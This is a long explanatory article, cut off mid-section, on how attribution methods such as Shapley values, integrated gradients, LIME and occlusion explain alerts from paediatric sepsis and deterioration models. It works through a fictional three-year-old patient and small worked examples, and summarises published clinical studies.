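# Non-localising attribution in clinical machine learning: what explanation methods can and cannot tell a clinician about why a child was flagged

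## The flagged child, the model and what "why" can mean

Many hospitals run software that uses a patient's electronic record to estimate how likely the patient is to become seriously ill in the coming hours or days. The estimate comes from a machine learning model, a formula that developers have fitted to the records of many past patients. In children's hospitals, two commonly predicted conditions are sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and deterioration, a decline steep enough to need intensive care. When a child's estimated risk passes a set limit, staff receive an alert, or flag.

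A clinician who receives a flag will usually want to know why the model flagged the child. The standard technical answer is an attribution, which divides the model's estimate for one patient among its inputs and gives each input a number. This list is easy to read when there are ten inputs, but some paediatric models have several thousand, and there may be no small set of inputs that accounts for most of the estimate. An attribution of that kind is non-localising, and it can be arithmetically correct without giving a nurse any specific reason for the flag.

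Hanna, a fictional patient, is three. Her father brings her to an emergency department on a winter evening after a day and a half of fever and coughing. The triage nurse records a temperature of 39.3 °C, a heart rate of 158, a respiratory rate of 36 and an oxygen saturation of 95%, and puts her in the middle of five triage categories. Hanna cries through most of the assessment. Her record shows a premature birth and another emergency visit nine days earlier. A doctor orders a blood count and a blood culture. Forty minutes after her arrival, before any results are back, a message appears on the nurse's screen warning that Hanna is at high risk of sepsis.

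### From a record to a flag

Before a model can score Hanna, software has to convert her record into features, each a single number. Her latest heart rate is one feature, and whether somebody ordered a blood culture (1 for yes, 0 for no) is another.

One measurement can become many features. In *Using Data-Driven Machine Learning to Predict Unplanned ICU Transfers with Critical Deterioration*, Shi, Muthu and colleagues (2022) turned 72 variables from the records of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia into 3,943 features. The variables were 26 laboratory tests, 5 vital signs and 41 kinds of nursing assessment. For each numeric test or vital sign, they computed 14 summaries, including the first, last, highest and lowest values, differences between these, and the slope of a line fitted to all the values. They split nursing assessments into separate findings, so that a cough recorded as both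 full and loose became two yes/no features, and they gave every zip code its own feature. Thirty-one numeric series yield at most 434 summaries, so most of the 3,943 features must be yes/no markers and counts. A fast heart rate enters such a model through the latest value, the maximum, the slope and several differences, so any credit for it is split among those features.

The model combines the features into a score, usually a probability. Many models first compute a sum, z, on the log-odds scale, where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1−p). Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the products. Gradient boosting, which several of the models below use, adds the outputs of many small decision trees. The formula p = 1/(1+e^(−z)) then converts z to a probability. Adding 1 to z always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the change in probability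 depends on where the child starts. It raises a probability of 0.5% to 1.3%, and one of 50% to 73%.

Suppose that the model in Hanna's hospital has 3,000 features and gives her a 4% probability of sepsis, while the overall rate among children who arrive there is 0.34%. Her log-odds are −3.18, and those of a child at the overall rate are −5.68. An attribution that uses the overall rate as its baseline therefore divides a difference of 2.50 among the 3,000 features (the next section gives the rules for doing so). If eight features account for 2 of the 2.50, a screen can show those eight. If the largest eight account for only 0.3, the attribution is non-localising.

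Whether Hanna's score of 4% triggers an alert depends on the threshold, which people choose. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how data scientists at The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids) show the clinical team what several thresholds would mean in alerts per month, sensitivity (the share of true cases that the model flags) and positive predictive value (the share of flags that are right). In the paper's hypothetical example, a model that predicts death might prompt a palliative care consultation. A strict threshold, at which half the alerts are right, gives about 7 alerts a month and misses many patients. A looser one gives about 49. The team is meant to consider how many alerts its staff can answer when it chooses. If Hanna's hospital has set its threshold at 2%, she is flagged; at 5% she would not be, though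 her score and its attribution would be the same. Part of the reason for any flag is therefore a decision about staffing and tolerable error, which dividing the score among features will not show.

### Models at the bedside, in silent trial and on paper

Published paediatric models vary widely in how close they are to clinical use. One commercial sepsis model is used at two emergency departments of a large paediatric health system. When a child's score passes the threshold, an alert interrupts the nurse, and clinicians call a "sepsis huddle", a short team meeting about the child. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared 268,102 visits before the model's introduction with 331,061 visits after it. Sepsis was rare in both groups, with 741 cases (0.28%) before and 1,114 (0.34%) after. When the evaluators accounted for the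 threshold in use and the timing of the alert, the model performed worse than its vendor had reported.

Treatment nevertheless became somewhat faster. The mean time to a first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change of borderline statistical significance, and the first fluid bolus came 16.7 minutes sooner (confidence interval 1.5 to 31.8 minutes). The proportion of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from 45 of 741 to 52 of 1,114, a difference that could be due to chance. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, other changes in care over the same years may account for some of the gain. The design also cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the huddle.

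SickKids builds its own models. Its programme keeps the hospital's records in a curated database of 18 linked tables, from which, as Yan and colleagues explain, software can extract thousands of features for every patient in the institution. One result is a model that estimates, on the morning after admission, whether a child with cancer will vomit in the next 96 hours. Yan, Guo, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective evaluation of a machine learning model to predict vomiting*, give its final size as 2,859 features. Its AUROC was 0.730 on past admissions. (AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen child who has the outcome above a randomly chosen child who does not; 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect.)

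The model then went through a silent trial, in which it scored live patients without clinicians seeing the results. The AUROC over 340 admissions was 0.716, so performance held up but was modest. According to SickKids' *AI helps predict and prevent chemotherapy-induced vomiting for kids with cancer*, the clinical team now uses the predictions when planning treatment. The registry entry *Vomiting Prevention in Children With Cancer*, on CenterWatch, lists a trial of 1,332 participants that runs to March 2027 with a single treatment group, so it will have no randomised comparison. Vomiting is a very different problem from sepsis, but the case shows that a model with nearly three thousand features is already informing the care of children.

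*P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of results, from a silent trial in a paediatric intensive care unit in Philadelphia. Between January and April 2026, the researchers ran a 550-variable model every half hour on the unit's patients, who ranged from newborns to 24-year-olds. More than half of the variables (335) concern medication. The model gave warning of 73% of 99 critical events, such as cardiac arrests and unplanned intubations, between 1 and 24 hours ahead. An existing rule-based tool caught 39%, and the staff's twice-daily huddles caught 23%. Only 4% of the model's alerts, however, preceded an event within that window. The system also computed an attribution for every prediction with SHAP, a family of methods based on a rule from game theory. As a check, the researchers ran a 12-variable version alongside the full one. It caught 69% of events,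 and the same 4% of its alerts were correct. The confidence intervals for the two versions overlap heavily, although the small version had been measurably worse at ranking patients in earlier retrospective work.

Another silent trial covered a narrower group of children, those in an emergency department who had received a fluid bolus and were bound for intensive care but had not yet had antibiotics. *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model* reports a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 60% in 1,058 such encounters, so the model would have flagged four in ten of the children without critical sepsis. The local model had an AUROC of 0.818, while a vendor's sepsis model reached only 0.575, barely better than chance. However, the vendor had presumably not designed its model for children whom doctors had already singled out as very ill.

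The remaining models have not been used in patient care. The largest study comes from the Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN), a group of American emergency departments. Alpern, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis*, trained models on 1,604,422 visits to five health systems and tested them on 719,298 later visits. They excluded children who met the criteria for sepsis during the first four hours and predicted which of the others would develop it within 48 hours of arrival. Gradient boosting reached an AUROC of 0.94 and logistic regression 0.92. The main predictors were the triage category, vital signs adjusted for age, and markers of chronic medical complexity.

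pCREST, a model for critical events anywhere in the hospital, works from a comparatively short list: age, vital signs, the concentration of oxygen the child is breathing, alertness, routine laboratory tests, a count of earlier chronic conditions, and whether the child is in the emergency department, on a ward or in intensive care. Strutz, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Predicting Critical Events Among Hospitalized Children*, used 135,621 admissions to three hospitals, developing the model on two of them and testing it on the third, where its AUROC was 0.86. It takes only the most recent value of each measurement. Neural networks that could also follow trends did no better. The paper shows Shapley values, the attributions on which SHAP rests, for a single 16-year-old at several points in one stay, and lists effective bedside explanation among the work still to do before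 anyone implements the model.

The Philadelphia deterioration model with its 3,943 features also belongs in this group. Shi and colleagues tested it on 57,233 past admissions to a single hospital, to predict transfers to intensive care 24 hours ahead. Only their neural network used all 3,943 features, and it did worst of the three models they compared, with an AUROC of 0.929. Gradient boosting reached 0.951 with 587 features, and a regression model reached 0.946 with 190. The researchers considered putting the regression into practice because it was simpler. A very long list of features is therefore sometimes convenient for the developer but unnecessary for the prediction. However, even 190 features are far more than anyone can read beside an alert.

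### Why most flags are wrong

Sepsis is so uncommon among children in emergency departments that even a good model will be wrong about most of the children it flags. At the 0.34% prevalence in the vendor evaluation, 340 children in 100,000 visits have or develop sepsis. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, both assumed for illustration, a model would flag 272 of them and miss 68. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the other 99,660, or 4,983. The positive predictive value is therefore 272/(272 + 4,983), or 5.2%, which means about nineteen flags in twenty are wrong.

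A flag from this model multiplies the odds of sepsis by 0.80/0.05 = 16, which adds 2.77 to the log-odds. That is strong evidence by medical standards, but the log-odds start at −5.68, so a flag raises them only to −2.91, which is again a probability of 5.2%. For half of its flags to be right at the same sensitivity, the model could wrongly flag only 272 of the 99,660 children without sepsis, a specificity of 99.7%.

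At a threshold that catches 90% of future sepsis cases, the gradient boosting model from PECARN has a specificity of 80.7% and raises 59 alerts for each child who will develop sepsis. pCREST raises only 6 alerts per true case at 80% sensitivity, in large part because critical events were more common at its test hospital, where 6.1% of patients had one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which is not a paediatric study, also found low positive predictive value and a heavy alert burden across 227,091 inpatient encounters in four American health systems, despite an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92.

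Every wrong flag takes up staff time and may mean a needle, a course of antibiotics or a night in hospital for the child. Staff who see about 18 wrong flags for each correct one also learn to dismiss flags. A clinician who dismissed every flag in the illustration would be right 95% of the time but would miss all 272 of the model's correct warnings. An explanation is therefore useful only if it helps clinicians tell the 272 correct flags from the 4,983 wrong ones, rather than just making them more sceptical or more trusting of every flag.

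A wrong flag also does not imply that the model has malfunctioned. If 4 in 100 children with Hanna's score turn out to have sepsis, then 4% was the correct estimate for all of them, even though 96 of the 100 flags are wrong. Some wrong flags come from a fault, such as a mistyped temperature or a feature that means something different in this hospital than in the one that supplied the training data. Others come from uncertainty about which feverish children have sepsis, and searching the model for a mistake will not find one.

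### Four questions in one

When the nurse asks why the alert fired for Hanna, the question can mean at least four things: which inputs moved Hanna's score, what change would lower it, what is wrong with Hanna, or whether the flag is right. In conversation, people shift between these questions without noticing and easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Attribution describes how much each input moved the model's score relative to a chosen baseline. It divides Hanna's 2.50 units among inputs such as the latest heart rate, the blood culture order and the visit nine days ago. This division can be exactly right or wrong about the model's arithmetic, regardless of what is happening in Hanna's body.

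Which features raised the score and what would lower it are separate questions, though both are about the model. Suppose one part of the model adds 2 units if the heart rate or the respiratory rate is high, and nothing further if both are. Both are high in Hanna's case, so an even-handed attribution gives each 1 unit. If only her heart rate returns to normal, the score will stay the same, because her fast breathing alone adds the 2 units. A nurse reading the attribution might instead expect the score to drop by 1. Some changes would also lower the score without helping the child. Cancelling the blood culture would remove that feature's contribution but would not affect any infection she has.

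Several of the inputs that move scores describe staff judgements and decisions rather than what is wrong in Hanna's body. A triage category records a nurse's judgement. A child's location in the hospital, one of the most important variables in pCREST, records where staff decided to put her. *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?*, a Children's Hospital Association article on the PECARN models, cautions that some predictive features may reflect clinicians' judgement as well as physiology. Suppose the triage category and the blood culture order head the list for Hanna. The doctor then learns mainly that staff were worried, which she already knew because she ordered the culture herself. Even a plainly physiological feature, such as a fast heart rate, can occur with sepsis, influenza, dehydration or anger.

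Whether the flag is right depends on whether Hanna has sepsis or goes on to develop it. If 25 children had records identical to hers in all 3,000 features, the model would give each of them 4%, and if that estimate is sound, one of them would have sepsis. All 25 would also receive the same attribution, because an attribution depends only on the model, the baseline and the features. The attribution therefore cannot distinguish the child with sepsis from the other 24. Distinguishing them requires information that was not in the record when the alert fired, such as a look at the child, the father's account, a test result or what happens in the next hour. In the Children's Hospital Association article, Elizabeth Alpern, who led the PECARN study, similarly describes a flag as a prompt for the team to reconsider a child who might otherwise seem low-risk.

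An attribution can still help indirectly with a wrong flag, and this is the best argument for putting one on the screen. The nurse knows things that the record does not contain, such as that Hanna was screaming when the monitor registered a pulse of 158. If the attribution shows that this reading contributed 1.5 of the 2.50 units, the nurse can take the pulse again once Hanna is calm, and the recalculated score may well fall below the threshold. This works only if the credit goes to something a person can check in a minute or two. If the same 1.5 units were spread over several hundred features, with 0.004 for a slope and 0.003 for a zip code, the nurse would have no reading to take again.

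## Computing an attribution for one flag

Explanation software calculates contributions, such as the 1.5 units for Hanna's heart rate, after the model has scored her record. The model does not store them, so the software usually runs it on altered copies of the record and records how the score changes. In most models, the amount a feature adds depends on the other features. A fast heart rate may add little for a child who is otherwise well and a lot for a child with fever and poor circulation. The software therefore needs a rule for dividing the combined effect of several features among them.

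### Shapley values by hand

The most common rule comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a group among its members. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much the profit rises when that person joins, over all the groups that might already be there. In a clinical model, features take the place of employees and the score takes the place of profit. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

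φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. To find v(S), the software runs the model with the child's own values for the features in S and baseline values for the rest, then subtracts the baseline score from the result. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that the features before i in a random ordering are exactly those in S. The second bracket is the change in v when feature i is added to S.

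A small example model has three yes/no features: fever (F), a fast heart rate (H) and slow capillary refill (C), meaning that colour returns slowly after someone presses on the skin. A child with none of these is the baseline, with log-odds of sepsis of −5.7, or a probability of about 0.33%. Relative to this baseline, fever or a fast heart rate alone adds 0.5 to the log-odds, and slow refill alone adds 1.0. Fever with a fast heart rate adds 1.5, fever with slow refill also adds 1.5, and a fast heart rate with slow refill adds 2.0. All three together add 3.0, which brings the log-odds to −2.7, or a probability of 6.3%.

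The features can arrive in six orders, and what each one adds depends on which features are there already.

| Order of arrival | Fever adds | Heart rate adds | Refill adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, H, C | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| F, C, H | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| H, F, C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| H, C, F | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C, F, H | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| C, H, F | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Average** | **0.75** | **1.00** | **1.25** |

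In the first row, adding fever raises the total from 0 to 0.5, adding heart rate raises it to 1.5, and adding slow refill raises it to 3.0. The formula combines the repeated terms. For fever, the combined terms are 1/3 × 0.5 when it is added first, 1/6 × 1.0 when it is added after heart rate alone, 1/6 × 0.5 after slow refill alone, and 1/3 × 1.0 after both. These sum to 0.75.

The heart rate gets 1.0, although it adds only 0.5 on its own. It adds an extra 0.5 in combination with fever and another 0.5 in combination with slow refill, and the Shapley rule splits each extra equally between the two features involved. The three shares sum to 3.0, the full distance from the baseline, so the attribution satisfies completeness. On the odds scale the shares multiply, raising the odds by factors of about 2.1, 2.7 and 3.5, or about 20 in total. The change in percentage points from each share depends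 on the starting probability.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual argument for this rule. Among methods that assign each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: they are complete, they give zero to a feature that never changes v, and they do not lower a feature's share when developers alter the model so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set. These conditions determine how to divide v, but they do not determine the baseline or how the software handles absent features, and v depends on both.

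### Thousands of features

Three features have eight possible sets, ten have 1,024, thirty have more than a billion, and the 3,000 features in Hanna's hospital have about 10^903. No computer can run the model that many times, so software has to use the model's structure or compute an estimate.

Logistic regression has a shortcut. If absent features take their average values, each feature's share on the log-odds scale is its weight multiplied by the difference between the child's value and the average. Gradient boosting also has a shortcut, TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced. A decision tree applies a short sequence of tests, such as whether the heart rate is above 150, and ends at a leaf that holds a number. Only the features on the path to a leaf can affect whether a child reaches it. TreeSHAP follows every branch and tracks the proportion of feature sets of each size that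 would lead to each leaf. It uses these proportions to compute the exact shares for each tree, then adds up the shares from all the trees.

The work is proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves in the largest tree and D the greatest depth. With 500 trees of 32 leaves and depth 5, that is 400,000 units of work, whether the hospital records 300 features or 3,000. The work for the direct calculation is proportional to T × L × n × 2ⁿ, where n is the number of features.

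Neural networks generally have no such exact shortcut, so developers often estimate their Shapley values by sampling. The software picks a random order, starts from the baseline, switches the features to the child's values one at a time and records how much the score changes at each step. It repeats this for many orders and averages each feature's changes. If it tried only the orders F, H, C and C, F, H in the small example, it would give fever 0.5, the heart rate 1.25 and slow refill 1.25. The share for fever is a third too low, but the shares still sum to 3.0 because every order ends at the child's full score. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the separate shares are accurate. Kernel SHAP, another popular estimator, scores a sample of feature sets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results.

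Lundberg and colleagues measured how much computation precise sampling takes, using records with 333 features from 3,939 people with chronic kidney disease. Keeping the variation in the estimates below 1% of the tenth-largest contribution would have taken almost two days of processor time for their experiments on these data. Sampling is often fast enough for a single prediction, but its noise matters more when contributions are small. If the amount a feature adds varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging 1,000 orders leaves an uncertainty of about 0.003. That is negligible beside a contribution of 1.5 but as large as the 0.003 that Hanna's zip code might contribute.

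Papers often average SHAP values over many patients. In *Accurate prediction of sepsis from pediatric emergency department to PICU*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed models with 28 variables on data from 1,697 children in Guangzhou. They ranked the variables by the average size of their SHAP values, ignoring the sign, and lactate, blood acidity and white cell count were among the highest. Such a ranking describes how a model behaves across a population, so a variable near the top may have contributed nothing to a particular child's score, or even lowered it.

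### Filling in absent features

The Shapley formula requires the model's score with some features absent, but most models require a number for every feature. Entering a blank does not solve this, because blanks also carry information. For example, a missing lactate result usually means that nobody ordered the test.

The simplest remedy is to insert the values of a single baseline child. More often, SHAP software averages the score over many replacement values, and there are two common ways to choose them. Interventional SHAP, which Chen and colleagues call marginal, draws the replacements from past patients without regard to the values it keeps. Suppose it keeps Hanna's latest heart rate of 158 but replaces her highest heart rate with 104, taken from a calm ten-year-old. The model then scores a child whose latest reading is above her highest, which is impossible. Its training data included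 no such child, so its output may be erratic.

Conditional SHAP draws only replacements that are plausible given the values that remain. If Hanna's latest heart rate stays at 158, for example, the replacement for her highest must be at least 158. This keeps the copies realistic but spreads credit across correlated features, even when the model uses only one of them. Chen and colleagues mention a mortality model built on survey data that did not use body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which did influence the score.

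Conditional values are also hard to compute. If the software looks for past patients who match on even a few precise measurements, it soon finds only the original patient. Developers therefore usually train a second model to estimate the missing values or the expected score, and any errors in that model enter the explanation. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) describes the same trade-off between how realistic the copies are and how much computation they require.

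TreeSHAP has conditional and interventional versions. At a split on an absent feature, the default version in Lundberg and colleagues' paper follows both branches and weights them by how many training patients went each way, which approximates conditional filling. The alternative, interventional version compares the child with individual past patients (200 in the paper's experiments). Two hospitals could therefore run TreeSHAP on the same model and child and display different numbers. The interventional version is better for a nurse who suspects a faulty reading, because it gives exactly zero to any feature the model does not use.

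### Integrated gradients, LIME and removal

Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks and other models whose output changes smoothly. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one feature changes slightly. The software draws a straight line from the baseline record to the child's record and moves along it in small steps. At each step it measures the gradient for every feature. It then averages these gradients and multiplies each average by the distance between the child's value and the baseline value:

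IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here x is the child's record, x′ is the baseline record, f is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the child's record. Implementations approximate the integral using a limited number of points. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) used 50.

*Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of why the whole line matters. A patient has a temperature of 38.9 °C, and a small change in either direction would barely alter the predicted risk, so the gradient at that point makes the fever look irrelevant. But the line from an earlier reading of 36.7 °C crosses the usual fever threshold of 38.0 °C, where the score may rise steeply.

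To apply the method to the three-feature model, let each feature take any value from 0 to 1. The formula 0.5F + 0.5H + C + 0.5FH + 0.5HC reproduces all the values of v given earlier. At a point α along the line, the gradient for the heart rate is 0.5 + α, which averages 1.0. The gradients for fever and refill average 0.75 and 1.25, so the attributions equal the Shapley values. The two methods always agree on formulas that contain only features and products of different features. They can differ on other formulas, such as F × H², where integrated gradients would give two-thirds of the credit to the heart rate and the Shapley rule would give it half.

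Integrated gradients is complete, apart from a small error from calculating it in steps, but it assumes that gradients are informative. A decision tree's output changes in jumps and is flat in between, so the method does not work on gradient-boosted trees. The straight line from the baseline to the child's record also passes through records that no child could have, including one with a value of 0.5 for whether a blood culture was ordered.

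LIME approximates the model near one child with a simpler model. The software makes many altered copies of the child's record and runs the full model on each. It then fits a linear regression to the scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The regression coefficients are the attribution. LIME relies on the model being roughly linear near the child, and somebody has to decide how far "near" extends. If the regression treats all eight combinations of the three features equally, the coefficients are 0.75, 1.0 and 1.25. If it uses only the child's record and the three copies that differ from it in one feature, they are 1.0, 1.5 and 1.5.

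In single-feature removal, or occlusion, the software replaces one feature, records how far the score falls, restores the feature and moves on to the next. For 3,000 features this takes 3,001 runs of the model. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaSHAP*, describe one version that inserts zeros or random noise and another that inserts values from the training data. Both rely on the assumption that a feature's effect equals the fall in score when that feature alone is replaced.

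| Method | Fever | Heart rate | Refill | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 3.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 3.00 |
| LIME, all combinations equal | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 3.00 |
| LIME, nearest copies only | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| Single-feature removal | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 4.00 |

Removal attributes 4.0 units when the score rose by only 3.0, because it credits the full extra from each combination to both features involved. It can also attribute too little. In the earlier example, where either a fast heart rate or fast breathing is enough to add the full 2 units, both features get zero and the 2 units are left unattributed. The same happens when several features record the same fast heart rate and any of them can replace another.

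However, removal correctly predicts how the score changes if one sign goes away. If the heart rate in the three-feature model returns to normal, the score drops by 1.5, not by the Shapley value of 1.0.

### The choice of baseline

All these attributions depend on whom the child is compared with, and a different comparison can change the order of the list. Suppose the doctor already knows that the child in the three-feature example has a fever, and wants a comparison with other feverish children. The baseline now includes fever, so its log-odds are −5.2 and only 2.5 units remain to divide. Fever gets nothing, and heart rate and slow refill tie at 1.25 each, whereas slow refill ranked first in the original list.

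Age makes this choice especially important in children. Infants normally have faster heart rates than older children. Imagine a model that adds 0.02 to the log-odds for each beat per minute and, to allow for this difference, subtracts 0.5 if the patient is under one year old. A six-month-old arrives with a heart rate of 145. Suppose the typical child in the department is older and has a rate of 115, and the typical infant has a rate of 140.

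| Baseline | Heart rate | Age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical child of any age | +0.60 | −0.50 | +0.10 |
| Typical infant | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |

Both rows are correct and have the same total, since the two baseline children happen to have the same score. The fast heart rate appears to be a strong warning, almost cancelled by the infant's age, when the baseline is all children, but it hardly matters when the baseline is other infants. A screen that listed only the features that raise the score would show the nurse the +0.60 for heart rate without the −0.50 for age, and so would present a heart rate that is ordinary for the infant's age as a reason to worry.

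An age-matched baseline can also hide a missing age term. If the developers had left that term out, the model would score this infant 0.60 above the typical child and give a similar, undeserved rise to every infant with an ordinary heart rate. The age-matched attribution would still be +0.10, so only the all-ages comparison would reveal the fault. The age-matched version is usually more useful to a clinician at the bedside, but a developer looking for the cause of wrong flags needs both. The PECARN models avoid much of this difficulty because their vital-sign inputs are already adjusted for age.

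In the best-known demonstration, Chen, Lundberg and Lee's *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) explained the predicted 15-year mortality of a 74-year-old man. When he was compared with the general population, his age and sex dominated the attribution. When he was compared with other older men, his sex no longer contributed, his age contributed less and his physical activity contributed much more. The paper recommends grouping baseline patients by characteristics that nobody can change, such as age and sex. Its 2019 forerunner, *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, made a similar comparison with men over 60 and noted that someone who appeared to be at high risk compared with the general population might have no cause for concern compared with his peers.

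Some software uses a record full of zeros as the baseline, which represents a patient with a heart rate of zero unless developers have rescaled the data. With this baseline, the attribution to a yes/no feature also depends on how the feature is coded. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a man's sex gets an attribution of zero if male is coded as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model where male is coded as 1. Using an average patient as the baseline avoids this dependence on coding, but that patient may be half male and half female. Averaging attributions over many real baseline patients solves both problems, but the designer still has to choose the patients.

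### Explaining a rise in risk since the last review

A clinician who has already assessed a patient mostly needs to know what has changed. As Kim and colleagues point out in *Delta-XAI*, a sepsis risk of 50% is good news if it was 90% earlier and alarming if it was 10%. An ordinary attribution compares the patient with a baseline population in both cases, and may list abnormalities the clinician dealt with hours ago.

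Hardt and colleagues were early to treat this as a separate problem. Their method, temporal integrated gradients, uses the patient's own earlier state as the baseline. The software copies the record up to the last review, then keeps the time of each later measurement but replaces its result with the last one available at the review. In their example, a patient's temperature is 37.2 °C at noon, 37.8 at one o'clock, 37.9 at two and 38.3 at three, and the last review was at half past one. The baseline temperatures are therefore 37.2, 37.8, 37.8 and 37.8. The software then applies integrated gradients along the line from the baseline record to the real one.

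Both records contain the same measurements at the same times, so the method attributes nothing to staff having taken a measurement. The list therefore includes only changes in the patient, but it can leave part of the rise unexplained. Suppose a child's log-odds were −4.5 at the last review and are −3.2 now, and the model gives −4.0 to the record with unchanged results. The attributions sum to 0.8, but the score rose by 1.3. The other 0.5 comes from the passage of time and the additional testing.

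The researchers tested the method on MIMIC-III, a database of mostly adult intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. A model estimated each patient's risk of dying in hospital every two hours from 12 to 24 hours after admission. It raised an alert if the risk had grown by at least half and was now 20% or more. The researchers chose 40 first alerts at random from patients with at least 40 new events, because a doctor could read through fewer without help. For each alert, every method picked three new results, each from a different test or vital sign. An intensive-care doctor and two medical students jointly rated, on a five-point scale, how likely each result was to mean that the patient had got worse. Results with either of the top two grades counted as correct.

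| Method | Share of top three correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.24 | 0.16–0.33 |
| Attention weights | 0.33 | 0.23–0.43 |
| Odds ratio | 0.52 | 0.42–0.62 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.47–0.68 |

Attention weights are numbers that some neural networks assign to earlier inputs while making a prediction. The odds ratio, which needs no neural network, compares how often a result in a given range occurs in patients who die and in those who survive. It still did almost as well as temporal integrated gradients, and the intervals overlap heavily. The two methods were also close in a second test on 100 cases of kidney injury, where the researchers knew the right answer because urine output and creatinine define the condition. Temporal integrated gradients ranked one of these two measurements first in 55% of cases, and the odds ratio did so in 53%.

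The averages hide a difference between the two methods that appears in one patient with presumed sepsis, whose risk had risen from 62.3% to 86.2%. The odds ratio selected a temperature of 39.3 °C, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%, which probably ranked high because ventilated patients often have it. Temporal integrated gradients selected the low urine output and two blood pressures that were only slightly low in absolute terms but well below the patient's readings over the previous hours. The raters accepted all three findings from temporal integrated gradients and rejected the oxygen level.

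These figures do not show that the explanations described the alerts correctly. Hardt and colleagues used one model to raise the alerts and separate models to generate the explanations, so that the quality of one would not affect their judgement of the other. They acknowledge that the explanations may therefore not be faithful to the alerts. The raters judged whether a result was worrying, but had no way to judge whether it had affected the score. The 0.57 therefore measures how well a method finds worrying results in a long record. The researchers left for future work the question of whether explanations help anyone identify false alerts.

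Later work has mostly tied the explanation more closely to the model that makes the prediction. In *Delta-XAI*, Kim and colleagues apply 14 existing attribution methods to a new function, the current score minus the previous score. If a method is complete and linear and keeps a fixed baseline, its attributions sum to the whole change in score and separate into the effect of new data, the changed effect of data the model had already seen, and the effect of losing old data that has dropped out of the model's time window. The paper also introduces SWING, a variant of integrated gradients whose path runs through the patient's actual recent history and so stays closer to realistic records.

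On MIMIC-III, an intensive-care dataset, removing the 50 data points that SWING ranked highest changed the prediction by a cumulative 0.024, compared with 0.013 for ordinary integrated gradients. The researchers also checked an example against published medical findings but, unlike Hardt and colleagues, did not have clinicians rate the output.

Other researchers have divided credit over time as well as among features. *DynSHAP* (2026), which explains predictions of how long a patient will remain free of an event, treats each feature at each time as a separate player. Forty features over 24 hours make 960 players, which can spread credit even more thinly. The paper also compares interventional with conditional filling, since a patient's measurements tend to be similar from hour to hour. *DynSurvX* (2026) first gives a measurement's whole history one share of the credit, then divides the history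 into intervals to find when it mattered. *Explaining Temporal Effects in Sepsis Prediction* separates the credit for a value from the credit for its position in time.

In *DeltaSHAP*, Kim and colleagues instead divide the change only among features with a new measurement at the latest step. They sample random feature orders and carry the previous value forward when a new one is absent. In tests on MIMIC-III, removing their top-ranked features moved the prediction 62% more than removing those of the next-best method. The restriction also keeps the list short, because few features change between two readings, but it ignores delayed effects and does not explain why the risk was already high. Hanna's flag appeared 40 minutes after she arrived, before she had a second set of vital signs, so a comparison with the last review cannot help explain it. Her model has only a general baseline to compare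 her with.

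## Measuring how widely the credit is spread

With a general baseline, every feature on which Hanna differs from the comparison patients can receive a share of her 2.50 units, and her record has 3,000 features. If the shares are tiny, the model may rely on hundreds of weak clues, or software may have split one strong clue into pieces before the model ran. In the second case, someone can recombine the pieces.

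### Why credit spreads

Suppose Hanna's fast heart rate contributes 1.0 to her log-odds, split equally among 20 features that the software derived from it, including the latest value, the maximum, the slope, the number of readings and a marker for whether the value is missing. Each feature then contributes 0.05. Her premature birth is a single yes/no feature that contributes 0.2, and nine other features contribute between 0.06 and 0.15 each. A top-ten list would put the premature birth first and leave out the heart rate, which moved the score five times as much.

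Real models split measurements into features on this scale. The gradient boosting model that Shi and colleagues built in Philadelphia took 427 of its 587 features from just 26 kinds of laboratory test, an average of about 16 features per test.

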